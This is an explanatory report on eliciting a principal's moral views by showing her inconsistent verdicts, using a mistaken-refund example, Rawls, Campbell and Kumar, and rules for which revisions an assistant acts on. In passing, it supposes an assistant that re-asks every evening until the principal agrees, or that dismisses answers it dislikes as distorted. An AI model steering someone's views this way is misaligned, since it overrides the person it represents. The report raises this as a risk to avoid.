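# Pointing out inconsistencies in a person's moral answers and inviting revision

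## The procedure and the ideas behind it

Someone who acts for another person sometimes needs to know that person's moral views about a situation that has never come up. One way to find out is to ask about several similar situations, look for answers that seem to conflict, point them out and ask whether the person wants to change any of them. Philosophers have worked in roughly this way since antiquity, mostly on their own and each other's opinions. Psychologists, health economists and designers of AI systems now use versions of it too.

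In this report, the principal is the person whose moral views the assistant asks about and on whose behalf the assistant acts. The assistant is the human or AI that asks the questions, points out the conflict and uses the answers afterwards. A verdict is a moral judgement about one case, such as "she must send this money back". A principle, such as "people should return what isn't theirs", covers any number of cases.

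### The steps, with a mistaken refund

Suppose the assistant looks after the principal's accounts and wants to know what she thinks about money that reaches her through other people's errors.

1. The assistant asks for verdicts on several cases. In one of them a small shop, run by its owner, refunds her £50 for something she never returned. She says that she must give it back. A few questions later a large retailer makes the same mistake for the same amount, and she says that she may keep it. In between come unrelated cases (a neighbour's misdelivered parcel, say), and with every answer the assistant asks how sure she is.

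2. The assistant looks for a pair of cases that seem alike but drew different answers. The two refunds match in the sum, the kind of error, the effort of putting it right and the chance that anyone will notice. The size of the business differs. At this point the assistant has only a suspicion, since the verdicts conflict only if the principal agrees that size makes no moral difference.

3. The assistant shows her both cases and both answers, side by side and in her own words, and asks whether she sees a difference that matters. The phrasing needs some care. "Which of these is wrong?" already assumes that one of them is.

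4. The assistant invites her to revise. She might decide that the retailer should get its money back too, or that she was too strict about the small shop. She might also keep both answers and explain that £50 hurts a shopkeeper and vanishes in a large firm's accounts. Say that she thinks it over and decides that size is beside the point: she would be keeping money that she knows belongs to someone else. The retailer gets its £50.

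5. The assistant records the result, which means the old verdict, the new one, her reason and the wording of the question. Overwriting the old answer would be simpler, but if she drifts back to it next month the assistant will want to know that she has been there before. Had she kept both answers, the record would contain the difference she named, and the assistant could try it on a harder case, such as a family-run franchise that trades under a famous brand.

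The procedure does not require the person to change her mind. She completes it just as fully if she looks at both answers and stands by them.

### Why past behaviour does not settle the matter

An assistant with access to years of someone's correspondence and bank statements may still need to ask about their moral views, because the same record usually fits several of them. Suppose the principal has returned every overpayment she ever received, whether from a market trader, a café or a friend who divided a bill badly. She may think that people must always return what belongs to someone else, that they must return it only when the loss would hurt, or that they owe this only to people they deal with face to face. All three views fit everything she has done so far. But they can give different answers when a bank credits £40,000 to her account in error, and a wrong guess by the assistant would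 then cost far more than £50.

The philosophy of science has a close parallel. *The Evolution of Induction*, an essay on how observations support general laws, describes a set of paired measurements that fit two different formulas. A simple rule of inference says that all values follow any formula that the examined values follow. This rule supports both formulas, although they contradict each other. Only a measurement at a point where the formulas differ can help decide between them, and the assistant's question about the large retailer serves the same purpose. The parallel is limited because a person may have no view about mistaken refunds from large retailers until someone asks, whereas a metal rod has a length whether or not anyone measures it.

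Behaviour is also an imperfect guide to what people think is right. They keep money they think they should return because returning it is a nuisance, or return money they think they could keep because they dread an awkward phone call. The assistant cannot wait until the bank makes its error to ask, because the principal could then keep or lose £40,000 depending on her answer, and under most accounts of good moral judgement, a personal stake is a reason to distrust what someone concludes.

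### From Socrates to wide reflective equilibrium

The oldest well-known example also concerns giving things back. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Socrates takes Cephalus to be suggesting that justice is telling the truth and returning what you have received. He then asks about a friend who lends you weapons, goes mad and wants them back. Cephalus agrees that you should not return them, so the definition fails. The conflict is between two things Cephalus himself accepts, and Socrates adds no doctrine of his own.

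In that conversation, the case overturns the rule. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, to whom *Reflective Equilibrium* (Kauppinen and Hirvelä 2022) traces part of the modern method, allowed either to be revised to fit the other. Writing about logic in 1955, he argued that rules of inference are justified by fitting the particular inferences we accept, and that those inferences are justified by fitting the rules. When the two conflict, we amend the rule if we are unwilling to accept the inference, and we reject the inference if we are unwilling to amend the rule. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle was a virtuous one.

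John Rawls had begun to apply a similar idea to ethics a few years earlier. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he proposed to find principles for settling conflicts of interest by studying the judgements of "competent" people, meaning people of ordinary intelligence who know the facts, keep an open mind and can imagine what other people's interests mean to them. He counted only judgements that met seven conditions. The judge must be safe from the consequences of the verdict, have nothing to gain from it and feel certain of it. The case must involve a real conflict of interests, preferably an everyday one, and the judge must have inquired into the facts and given everyone concerned a hearing. Competent judges at other times and places must reach the same verdict on similar cases. Finally, the judgement must not come from deliberately applying an ethical principle, because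 Rawls wanted to use these judgements to test principles and could not do so if the principles had produced them.

The refund answers do rather badly by this standard. The cases are invented, which is enough to rule them out, and a verdict that changed within minutes of a follow-up question is unlikely to count as stable. But the invented case has one advantage under Rawls's standard, because the principal has no actual £50 to gain. When an assistant asks in advance about rare events, the demand for real cases conflicts with the demand for disinterested judges.

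The same article gives an early description of what happens when someone points out a conflict. Rawls observed that people often blame others for their character in ways that conflict with the rule that nobody deserves moral condemnation for traits they would have had whatever they chose. When shown the conflict, they frequently decide that their judgement was mistaken and accept the rule. Rawls offered no data for "frequently", which was his impression of how such conversations go. He added that it is desirable, though not essential, to find out what went wrong with the original judgement, perhaps a factual error or a narrow bias. If the principal can say what misled her the first time, an assistant has better grounds for trusting her new answer than if she had only changed her mind.

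Rawls named the method in 1971 in *A Theory of Justice*. The revised edition (Rawls, 1999) reduces the seven conditions to a looser test. A considered judgement is a moral judgement made with confidence and under conditions favourable to judging well. Rawls sets aside answers that people give hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. This account omits the rule against hypothetical cases.

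Critics of the demand for confidence include Joseph Raz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he objected that a lack of confidence may make a judgement likely to be given up during reflection but is no reason to exclude it beforehand. The entry's example is a person with far-right commitments who also feels a faint, unsure pull towards equality and liberty. Excluding the unsure judgements would remove the ones that might have corrected the rest. An assistant faces a more ordinary version of this problem because it asks about cases that past behaviour leaves open, where the principal is likely to hesitate. If it keeps only her confident answers, it may be left mostly with answers to questions it didn't need to ask.

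Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches after adjusting judgements, principles and background beliefs until they fit together. Rawls calls it an equilibrium because judgements and principles at last coincide, and reflective because the person knows which principles the judgements follow and where those principles come from. It may not last, since a new case can upset it.

How far the adjustment may go depends on which principles and arguments the person considers. Rawls distinguished two versions. In one, the person considers only principles close to their existing judgements and smooths out a few irregularities, so the result describes their sense of justice more or less as it stands. In the other, they consider every plausible conception of justice and the arguments for it, which may transform their sense of justice. Philosophers now call the results narrow and wide reflective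 equilibrium. Rawls held that moral philosophy should be concerned with the wide kind, though he doubted that anyone could fully reach it.

Norman Daniels argued for wide reflective equilibrium in a 1979 article. *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics* (Daniels, 1996) restates his objection that consistency between judgements and principles proves too little, since a person's judgements may reflect only class, culture, self-interest or historical accident. Daniels therefore added background theories, including theories about what persons are and how societies work, as a further check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he also required these theories to have some support independent of the judgements they are meant to back up.

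The refund example illustrates both points. Suppose the principal is lenient about the large retailer because she believes that such firms budget for errors and that no individual loses anything. She or the assistant can check this, since it is a claim about how businesses operate. If the firm turns out to dock the cashier's wages, her verdict loses its support, even if no one has compared it with the small shop case. But if she believes the claim only because she would like to keep the £50, her belief adds no support to the verdict.

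### Conflicts between cases and conflicts with a principle

Most of this history concerns a clash between a principle and a case, or between a principle and a settled conviction. Resolving such a clash can take considerable work, even in a simplified example. Kauppinen and Hirvelä imagine a woman, Oona, who wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She starts with six convictions, two rival principles and three background beliefs. She drops one conviction because she suspects it comes from envy, settles on a principle, and finally revises that principle and four of her remaining convictions.

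The customer with the mistaken refund never states a principle. She gives different verdicts on two cases and then accepts that the cases do not differ in any morally relevant way, which is enough to create a conflict. This report is about this kind of conflict, called a case-case inconsistency. Kumar and May's *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress* also treats "consistency reasoning" and "principle reasoning" as separate forms of moral thought, and Kumar has developed a model of consistency reasoning with Richmond Campbell.

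Working with pairs of cases suits an assistant because people can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. Rawls compared the sense of justice to a native speaker's sense of grammar. Speakers recognise a well-formed sentence at once, but the principles that would explain this skill go far beyond any grammar they could recite. An assistant that asked people for their moral principles would collect rules they were taught and only half remember, whereas asking about cases draws on the skill itself. The drawback is that a conflict between two verdicts doesn't show which one should change, and a principal may resolve it by giving up the better of her two answers.

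### Which revisions count, and were they found or made?

Most recent writers use reflective equilibrium to justify moral beliefs. Kauppinen and Hirvelä point out that in the 1970s Rawls also described a more modest inquiry into the moral conceptions that people "hold, or would hold, under suitably defined conditions". An assistant's job is closer to this descriptive project, because the assistant needs to know what the principal thinks about the retailer's £50, whether or not she is right, before it can act for her.

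The phrase "hold, or would hold" covers two situations. The principal may have already believed that the size of a business is irrelevant and failed to apply this to the retailer, so in revising her answer she reports a view she already had. Or she may have had no opinion about size until the assistant put the two cases next to each other. In that case the questioning helped produce her opinion, and different questions, or the same ones in another order, might have led her to a different one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning*, the order in which hypothetical moral cases are presented strongly affects how people think about them, even professional philosophers. Rawls noticed that the course of reflection might affect where a person ends up, but he declined to pursue the matter, calling it useless to speculate.

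An assistant that intends to act on a principal's moral answers has to find out which revised answers it may act on in place of the earlier ones, and whether its questions brought out a view she already held or gave her a new one.

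## When two moral verdicts conflict and how the conflict can be removed

The principal's first verdicts on the two refunds contradict each other only if she also accepts a similarity claim, the claim that two cases do not differ in any morally relevant way. She then holds three things:

- It is wrong to keep the small shop's £50.
- It is permissible to keep the large retailer's £50.
- The two cases are alike in every morally relevant way.

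At least one of these claims is false, but logic alone can't show which. She could call each act wrong or permissible, and she could regard the cases as alike or not, so she has eight possible positions. Logic rules out only the two in which the cases are alike and the verdicts differ. The other six allow her to return both refunds, keep both, or treat the businesses differently for a reason. She could also be consistent and still be mistaken on every point.

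### Why a moral difference needs some other difference

The three claims clash because of a further premise that people rarely state. If one act is wrong and another isn't, something else about them must differ too, such as who gets hurt or what someone promised. Philosophers call this the supervenience of the moral on the non-moral. If two refunds and their circumstances were identical, but someone still called it wrong to keep one and fine to keep the other, we would wonder what they meant by "wrong". Most moral philosophers, including many who disagree about most other things, accept the premise.

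Supervenience requires only that a difference in verdict rest on some difference between the cases. Any two real cases differ in something, if only the date, so supervenience alone never forces anyone to judge two real cases alike. People call a feature morally relevant when it can support a different verdict. Once the principal agrees that the refunds differ in no such feature, her verdicts have to match, but deciding whether to agree is the hard part.

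In *Moral Consistency Reasoning Reconsidered*, Paulo (2019) gives three reasons to care about consistency between moral verdicts. First, when two beliefs contradict each other, at least one is false, so consistency is a minimum condition for getting things right. Second, people want to feel that they have integrity, and they lose that feeling when they catch themselves judging like cases differently. Third, people find it hard to trust someone whose moral responses they cannot predict. An assistant has a practical version of this third problem, since it must predict what the principal would say about refunds it has never asked her about.

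### Four ways to respond

The principal can remove the conflict by changing her verdict on the small shop and deciding that she may keep both refunds. But this commits her to much more than keeping £50. It also seems to imply that she could rightly have kept the overpayment she once returned to a market trader, and she should check whether she can accept that.

If she changes her verdict on the retailer instead, as she did in the example, she takes on other commitments. Her reason was that she would be keeping money she knows belongs to someone else. That reason applies to 50p as well as £50, and to a parking machine that gives too much change.

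She can also deny the similarity claim by saying that losing £50 hurts a shopkeeper but makes no difference to a large firm. She then keeps both verdicts without conflict, because she no longer thinks the cases are alike.

Finally, she can leave the conflict unresolved. She agrees that the cases are alike, finds that she can't give up either verdict, and admits that something must be wrong. Her recorded answers then look the same as if she had denied the similarity claim, but the assistant should treat them differently. If she had named a difference between the cases, the assistant could apply it to the next business that makes a mistake. When she leaves the conflict unresolved, the assistant learns only that her view is unsettled.

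People sometimes choose to leave a conflict alone. *Reasons or rationalizations* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier study in which Edward Royzman and colleagues interviewed four participants and pointed out inconsistencies in their answers about a taboo act. Two changed their verdict on the act, one changed her position on a general norm, and one left the inconsistency unresolved. An unresolved conflict doesn't have to be a sign of carelessness. Brand-Ballard (2003) considers the possibility that common morality, the norms people share in everyday life, is inconsistent. If it is, someone could learn it faithfully and still end up with conflicting verdicts.

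### Telling an insight from an excuse

When the principal says that the size of the business matters, she may have worked out what had bothered her about the small shop all along. Or she may want to keep £50 and have picked the first difference she could find between the two businesses as a justification. She could say the same thing in either case, so the assistant needs a way to find out whether she means it.

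The usual way to test a proposed difference between two cases is to apply it to new ones. Kumar and May imagine someone who objects to cruelty towards dogs but accepts the treatment of pigs on factory farms. When a friend asks what the difference is, she says that dogs are intelligent. The friend then tells her a story about how intelligent pigs are. If intelligence was really her reason, she should now worry about the pigs. If she drops intelligence and looks for another difference, intelligence probably wasn't her reason.

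The assistant can do the same with the refunds. The principal says the loss hurts a shopkeeper but not a large firm, so the assistant might ask about a small shop whose millionaire owner runs it as a hobby. By her own reasoning, she may keep that money. The assistant might also put her in the retailer's place. Suppose she accidentally pays a struggling student £50 too much for a second-hand bicycle and would never miss the money. May the student keep it? If she wants it back, either harm isn't her reason or she has left out part of her reason.

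McHugh and colleagues use a similar standard in their research on moral dumbfounding, in which someone keeps a moral judgement but can't give a reason for it. Royzman's team had argued that people who seem dumbfounded do have reasons, because they endorse one when a researcher offers it. McHugh and colleagues replied that agreeing with a reason is poor evidence that a judgement is based on it. They also wanted participants to state the reason in their own words and apply it consistently in other situations. Few participants met all these conditions with reasons based on harm. Similarly, if an assistant suggests a difference ("is it because the firm is so big?") and the person says yes, that is poor evidence that the difference explains their judgements.

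People can also be selective about which general reasons they apply to a case. In *The motivated use of moral principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked people whether it was permissible to sacrifice one innocent man to save a greater number. Political liberals were more likely to endorse the reasoning for sacrifice when the man had a stereotypically White American name, though few of them would have said the name was morally relevant. The assistant could therefore also change a detail that the principal says is irrelevant and see whether she still endorses the same reason.

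Neither result of the fresh-case test is conclusive. A principal who fails it may have had a real reason but described it badly, for instance by talking about size when she cared about harm. One who passes may have invented the reason on the spot. Kumar and May point out that people who justify a judgement after the fact often feel bound to live up to the justification, particularly when they have given it to friends or family. So passing the test shows that she is prepared to live by the difference she named, which is useful to an assistant even though that difference may not have produced her original answers.

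### Campbell and Kumar's model

Campbell and Kumar published their model of consistency reasoning in 2012, and Campbell developed it further in 2014. They intend it to describe both what people do and what people should do.

Paulo quotes the wartime story they use to illustrate it. Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter on the run from the Nazis, collapses snow-blind at a family's door. The family starts to nurse him, but if the Nazis find out, they will murder the whole family. The mother reluctantly concludes that they must hand him over. Her son Marius then asks what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the one at their door. The idea of that family surrendering Marius repels her and the others, and they see no morally relevant difference between the two young men. They decide to do all they can to save Jan.

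The model's inputs are a person's responses to particular cases that seem similar to her. Campbell and Kumar write that the cases must be similar "by one's own lights", as quoted by Rehren and Blunden (2024) in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*. The responses can be beliefs, emotions or urges to act, so Campbell and Kumar define the conflict in terms of action. Two responses to similar cases are practically inconsistent if they would lead to incompatible actions if the two cases were the same case. The mother cannot both shelter and surrender a single fugitive, so her responses to Jan and to Marius are practically inconsistent even though they concern two people.

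The model gives separate roles to fast, automatic intuition and slow, deliberate reasoning. Paulo explains its five steps with an example from Peter Singer. In 1972, Singer asked why most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond, even if it ruins a new suit, but may buy luxuries with money that could have fed a starving child abroad.

1. Intuition produces the two verdicts: you must save the drowning child, and you needn't feed the starving one.
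2. Reasoning picks up that the cases are similar and the verdicts differ. It may suggest a relevant difference, such as distance, and the person then consults her intuition about whether distance matters in itself.
3. If it doesn't seem to matter, she feels the inconsistency as discomfort and wants to be rid of it.
4. She thinks the matter over. She may revise the "less tenable" of the two responses, in which case the process ends. Otherwise she looks for another difference, for example that she is the only person who can reach the pond, while many people could help the child abroad.
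5. She tries the new difference on a new case. Singer puts other people around the pond, all doing nothing. If she still thinks that she must wade in, the presence of other possible helpers doesn't explain her verdicts, and she goes back to the first step.

People therefore use intuition twice, first to reach the verdicts and later to judge whether a proposed difference between the cases matters. They use reasoning to notice the conflict and to construct cases that test each difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this among the more optimistic accounts of how people cope when their fast and slow moral thinking disagree. However, Rehren and Blunden doubt that the experiments Campbell and Kumar cite show consistency reasoning at all.

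The model has no formula for finding the less tenable response. In both examples the person gives up the verdict she is less sure of. Marius's mother is much more certain about her son than about Jan, and Singer expects his readers to be surer about the pond than about famine. But the mother's confidence comes partly from loving Marius. Rawls, who wanted judges with nothing to gain from their verdicts, would have rejected her response to the Oslo case and kept the one about the stranger. One could reply that thinking about Marius made her see that Jan was also a boy in danger, which her fear for the family had kept her from seeing. The difference in confidence would be the same on either account, so we can't use it to decide which is right. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay defending Rawls's method, leaves the choice to the person concerned.

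Campbell and Kumar write that someone who leaves a conflict standing must "give up any semblance of having a good reason for either of the responses". This seems too strong. If two clocks show different times, at least one is wrong, but their owner still has a better idea of the time than someone with no clock. Similarly, the principal may have decent grounds for each of her verdicts while knowing that one of them must be wrong.

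Wide reflective equilibrium differs from this model. It requires a person to formulate principles, while Marius's mother never states one. (She may be following one without knowing it, perhaps a ban on using a person as a means of averting harm.) It deals in beliefs, whereas Campbell and Kumar give emotion and motivation a central part. It extends to everything a person thinks about morality, but someone practising consistency reasoning can stop as soon as two cases agree. That makes consistency reasoning much easier to carry out in a conversation, but it also means that nobody has to check the background beliefs. The principal may drop her leniency towards the retailer without asking whether large firms really absorb such losses, which Daniels would have wanted her to settle. The two methods can work together, though, because a factual belief about retailers can enter consistency reasoning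 as a proposed difference between the cases.

### From pairs of cases to rules

Paulo accepts the model as largely correct for similar cases but thinks it covers too little of moral life. Most moral problems come up one at a time, so anyone who wants to use consistency reasoning has to remember or invent a second case for comparison. Even then, the method mainly rules out combinations of answers and gives no direct guidance on what to do.

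Some hard choices also involve no inconsistency. Paulo's example is the student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre, in occupied Paris, whether to stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. The student couldn't do both, but he hadn't judged two similar cases differently, since caring for a mother and fighting an occupier are different things, and both were good. The difficulty lay in his circumstances, so changing his mind about one of them would not have removed it.

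Paulo turns to casuistry, the practice of reasoning from particular cases, to deal with such problems, and models his version on the common law. A judge describes the case, identifies the question it raises, reasons about it, states a ruling and derives the result from the ruling. Later judges follow the ruling. In Paulo's version, a person who has resolved a moral case states a tentative rule and applies it directly to new cases that clearly fit. If the fit is doubtful, she reasons by analogy and uses consistency reasoning to check whether the old and new cases are alike.

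Her rule may be too broad. For such cases, Paulo borrows the legal technique of distinguishing, in which a judge narrows the rule of an earlier case. He takes two requirements from Joseph Raz. The new rule must be the old one with a further condition added, and it must still justify the decision in the earlier case.

Suppose the principal has decided to repay both businesses and adopts the rule "return money that someone has paid you by mistake". She reports the error to the retailer, and an employee with the authority to decide tells her to keep the £50 because processing it would cost more. She narrows the rule by adding "unless the payer knows about the mistake and tells you to keep it". The narrower rule meets both of Raz's conditions, since the small shop's owner had not told the principal to keep the money and would still be repaid. An exception for small shops would fail because the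 new rule would no longer support the decision to repay the small shop. Requiring new exceptions to be consistent with earlier decisions makes it harder to add one whenever the rule becomes inconvenient.

Paulo admits that these conditions don't solve the student's dilemma. They limit how the student may amend his norms about family and country, but he still has to choose between the amendments they allow.

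A rule is useful to an assistant because the assistant can apply it to refunds it never asked about. But two verdicts are consistent with many different rules, just as years of returned overpayments were. If the assistant writes the rule itself, it should show the principal the wording before applying it to a £40,000 case.

### Objections to the demand for consistency

Moral particularists such as Jonathan Dancy hold that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. In Plato's example, someone has borrowed weapons from an owner who has since gone mad and badly wants them back. An owner's eagerness to have something back is normally a reason to return it, but here it is a reason to keep the weapons from him.

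If particularists are right, matching two cases feature by feature does not show that they are morally alike, because the same feature may work differently in each. The test for excuses also becomes less reliable. Harm to the payer might matter for refunds but not for the student's bicycle, and a principal who answered accordingly could be showing good judgement. Paulo warns against what Shelly Kagan called the additive fallacy, the assumption that a reason makes the same contribution wherever it occurs, so he allows exceptions to all his rules.

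The best reply is that particularism is compatible with supervenience. If the owner's eagerness counts for returning an umbrella and against returning a sword, something else differs between the cases. Here, the owner is mad and the sword is dangerous. A particularist can therefore ask the principal to look for whatever changes how the feature counts. She may not find it at once, so the assistant should be slow to call her answer an excuse, but "every case is different" doesn't explain her verdicts until she has some idea how the cases differ. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Principled Ethics* rejects five forms of particularism but also concedes that no moral principle can be applied mechanically to give correct judgements.

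In the blog essay *You're allowed to be inconsistent*, Nate Soares describes an error he calls "false consistency", in which people with conflicting thoughts or desires silence all but one of them to appear consistent. His character Carol says that a homeless person who steals $10,000 from a middle-class family should get five years in prison. When asked about a rich banker who steals $10 million, she first thinks of about ten years, but then remembers her previous answer, feels under pressure and says life. If she did this only to be consistent, without examining the two impulses, she may have suppressed a concern that she couldn't yet put into words.

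Carol's first two answers were consistent. The thefts differ a thousandfold in size, and five years for the smaller one implies life for the larger only if she also has a view about how sentences should rise with the sum. She responded to the feeling of being caught out, which people can have without contradicting themselves. An assistant could easily cause that feeling in a principal by putting two of her answers side by side.

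Soares treats inconsistencies as red flags to investigate, and recommends mediating between the conflicting parts of oneself until each has been heard. This answers most of his own worry, because he objects to settling the conflict hurriedly. Delay has a drawback when a decision is due, and he accepts that people must sometimes act on their best judgement first and deal with the remaining doubts later. The assistant can help by asking well before any money arrives, and by accepting "I don't know yet" as an answer.

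Nora Hämäläinen goes further and defends inconsistency itself. In *Inconsistency in Ethics* (2020), she argues that philosophers often remove the inconsistencies of moral life too early. She thinks inconsistency helps people respond to the different values and needs in everyday situations and adapt their moral understanding when conditions change. The principal's two answers might be an example. The principal thinks about a person when dealing with the small shop and about an impersonal system when dealing with the retailer, and a single policy on refunds could make her worse at noticing either.

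Some of what Hämäläinen values is compatible with consistency. If the shopkeeper's vulnerability matters, the principal can name it as a relevant difference and keep both verdicts. If she can find no difference, it is harder to say she is being responsive, since it is unclear what she would be responding to. An unresolved conflict can help someone adapt by prompting her to rethink an old norm, but only if she eventually does so. Hämäläinen grants that consistent beliefs promote clarity and responsibility and are easier to communicate. These benefits matter more when someone else has to act on the beliefs. A person can hold two attitudes to refunds for years, but her assistant has to decide whether to send the £50 back.

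### The assistant's own moral premise

When the assistant compared the two refunds, it ignored the weather and the colour of the receipts. Ignoring them was already a moral judgement. Nobody would dispute it, but many people would dispute that the size of a business is irrelevant. As Paulo observes, consistency reasoning depends on an independent understanding of which features matter, which the logic of the three claims does not supply.

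Suppose the assistant tells the principal, "These cases are the same, so one of your answers must be wrong." The second half of the sentence follows from the first, but the first half is an opinion about ethics that a thoughtful person could disagree with. If she accepts it because she trusts the assistant, or because she wants the conversation to end, her new verdict rests on the assistant's view of large retailers. Singer's argument relies on the same kind of premises, that distance doesn't matter and that other people's inaction is no excuse, but his readers can at least see that he is trying to persuade them.

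The assistant would be wrong to keep quiet about conflicts altogether. In *Do people better recognize inconsistencies in others' moral judgments than their own?*, Luptakova, Galizzi and colleagues (2025) found that people are more likely to recognise inconsistency in other people's judgements than in their own. Their two online experiments used representative samples of the UK population (814 and 1,623 people). The principal may therefore need someone else to present the two refunds together.

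Marius did this for his mother by asking what she would have another family do for him, and he let her decide whether his case was like Jan's. An assistant can ask in the same way, although its choice of cases will still hint at what it thinks. It should also record who first called the cases alike. If the assistant did and the principal only went along, her changed verdict on the retailer is weak evidence of what she thinks about the next large firm that sends her money by mistake.

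## Which revisions have authority, and whether they reveal a view or create one

On Monday the principal says she may keep the large retailer's £50. On Tuesday, after comparing it with the small shop's, she says she must return it. If the retailer makes the mistake on Wednesday, the assistant needs a rule for choosing between her two answers. Her Tuesday answer is an authoritative revision if the assistant is entitled to act on it instead of the earlier one.

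### Five rules an assistant could follow

The simplest rule is to follow the person's latest answer. We treat most instructions this way, and a later answer has the benefit of whatever the person learned in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Michael DePaul similarly gives a person's first moral beliefs no priority over later ones, so someone might read Marx or Nietzsche, undergo a moral conversion and drop most of their earlier beliefs. Catherine Elgin gives initial beliefs a weak presumption in their favour, because a person may have made their later beliefs fit together only by ignoring awkward considerations.

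The rule fails when the assistant decides when to stop asking, because it can then choose which of the principal's answers is the last. For example, if the principal wavers about the retailer, an assistant that thinks she ought to return the money could ask again every evening until she agrees.

An assistant could instead follow whichever answer the principal gave with more confidence. People are less likely to change confident answers for no reason, and Rawls also required that people revise their judgements "with conviction and confidence". But thinking about a hard question often makes people less sure. Suppose the principal is 90% sure that she should report a colleague who claimed too much in expenses. She then learns that the firm has underpaid him for months, and becomes 60% sure that she should say nothing. The assistant would follow her first answer, although she gave it before she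 knew about the underpayment.

A rule about conditions handles that case better. The assistant keeps the answer she gave when she was closer to Rawls's conditions for a considered judgement, such as being calm and well informed. This goes wrong when being upset made her notice something. Suppose she says, calm at her desk, that keeping a shopkeeper's £50 is harmless. A week later her brother's shop closes, and that night she says in tears that keeping the money is rotten. Under the rule, the assistant keeps the calm answer, though her brother's troubles may have taught her what £50 means to a small shop.

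Someone also has to decide which conditions are good for moral judgement. Kauppinen and Hirvelä distinguish influences that a person regards as distorting from those that actually distort her judgement. If the assistant decides what distorted her judgement without asking her, it can discard any answer it disagrees with on the grounds that she was tired.

One remedy for the tearful answer is to ask again when she has calmed down. Lenman (2015), in *Moral Inquiry and Mob Psychology*, treats stability under reflection as the central virtue of a considered judgement. On his account, what we judge when frightened or upset counts only if we still stand by it once we are calm. An assistant could therefore act only on revisions that the principal still endorses after, say, a month. This filters out answer noise (variation in a person's answers that reflects no change of view) and answers she gave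 to please the questioner.

But people also slide back into their old views for poor reasons. She decides on Sunday that she must return the retailer's money, gets a large bill for her car, and by the end of the month thinks she may keep the money. The assistant would then discard Sunday's revision, though the car bill seems a worse guide to her moral views than Sunday's reflection. Waiting a month is also no use if the bank wants a reply by Friday.

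Finally, the principal can choose the rule herself before any conflict arises. She might say, "If I change my mind while talking to you, ask me again in a week. For anything under £100, go with my latest answer." This protects her from an assistant that picks whichever rule gives the answer it prefers. It fails when she didn't foresee the conflict. Suppose she knows that she is easily persuaded and tells the assistant to stick to her first answers. She then mistakes a charity for an insurance company and says that she may keep an overpayment from it. Under her own rule, the assistant must ignore her when she corrects herself. She could change the rule, but if the assistant accepts the change because it is her latest instruction, it is again following her latest answer.

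An assistant can combine these rules. It might let the principal choose the defaults, act on her latest answer when little is at stake, and ask her twice before moving £40,000. But we can't judge whether a combination works well without knowing what the assistant is trying to get right.

### Describing a view and deciding what to think

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguished two readings of reflective equilibrium, as Eggleston (2010) explains in *Practical Equilibrium*. On the descriptive reading, the method accurately describes the moral view a person or group holds. On the deliberative reading, which Scanlon treats as primary, it is a way of figuring out what to believe about morality.

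The two readings can lead to opposite assessments of the same revision. Suppose the principal has thought for years that nobody wrongs a large company by keeping its money. The assistant shows her the small shop case, and she finds the comparison convincing and changes her mind. The conversation went well if the aim was to help her deliberate, but if the aim was to describe her view, it changed the view it was supposed to measure.

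Even a careful description can change the view it describes. Eggleston quotes Rawls, who calls moral philosophy Socratic and writes that we may want to change our judgements once we see the principles behind them, even if the principles fit them perfectly. Suppose the assistant tells the principal, correctly, that all her answers follow the rule "keep whatever nobody will miss". She may dislike the rule when she hears it stated, and give up her view for that reason.

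Lenman thinks philosophers distinguish too sharply between describing one's moral outlook and working out what to think. Someone who asks what moral outlook she could happily endorse after careful reflection is asking about herself, so in a sense she wants a description. But she can't answer by observing herself, since she has to work out what to think. He calls the two activities continuous, though not equivalent.

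It seems right for an assistant to describe where a person's own thinking leads, and not only what she said before she had thought. The risk is that the assistant does the thinking for her. If it works out what would be right about the retailer's £50 and attributes the answer to her, it is no longer representing her.

### What a better-informed self would want

Ideal-adviser theories offer one way to define where a person's thinking should lead. They mainly concern what is good for people or what people have reason to do, but we can also apply them to moral verdicts. In the 1980s Peter Railton proposed that something is good for a person if a better-informed version of that person would want them to want it. This adviser has full and vivid knowledge of the person's actual situation and makes no errors of reasoning. Michael Smith developed a similar account of reasons for action in *The Moral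 Problem* (1994). Smith's account adds a requirement that the adviser's desires form a coherent whole, and he expected fully rational advisers to converge on the same advice.

The better-informed self gives advice rather than a model to copy. If the principal knew everything, she would know which of the retailer's departments handles refunds and would have no reason to ring the switchboard. Because she doesn't know, she does have a reason to ring, and her better-informed self would advise her to.

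On this approach, a revision has authority if the principal's better-informed self would want the assistant to act on it. That explains why her second answer about the colleague's expenses takes priority over her first, even though she was less sure of the second. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* defends a related position in economics. It distinguishes theories that define welfare by people's actual preferences from theories that use informed or ideal ones, and argues that philosophers and economists may rely on informed-preference theories despite their difficulties.

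David Sobel objected to full-information theories in 1994, arguing that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. The most promising solution he found was an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next, but he doubted that it would work. Refunds raise a small version of the problem. One person may have spent ten years counting the till in a failing shop, and another ten years writing off errors in a retailer's head office. Both may know all the facts about refunds and still find each other's reactions strange. An adviser who had done both jobs might react differently depending on which came last.

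Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed adviser may not be a possible person. To appreciate very different lives from the inside, the adviser would need traits and concerns that don't fit together in one personality. If all that information changed a person beyond recognition, it is also unclear why she should defer to who she had become.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds a limit within Railton's own formula. The informed self can't want the actual person to want something that would be irrational for her to want, so the actual person must have some rational way of acquiring the desire. What the informed self could reasonably want for her therefore depends on what it could reliably convey to her. So an assistant that is sure the principal would think differently about retailers if she had read more economics should go by what she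 thinks now until it can give her reasons she can assess.

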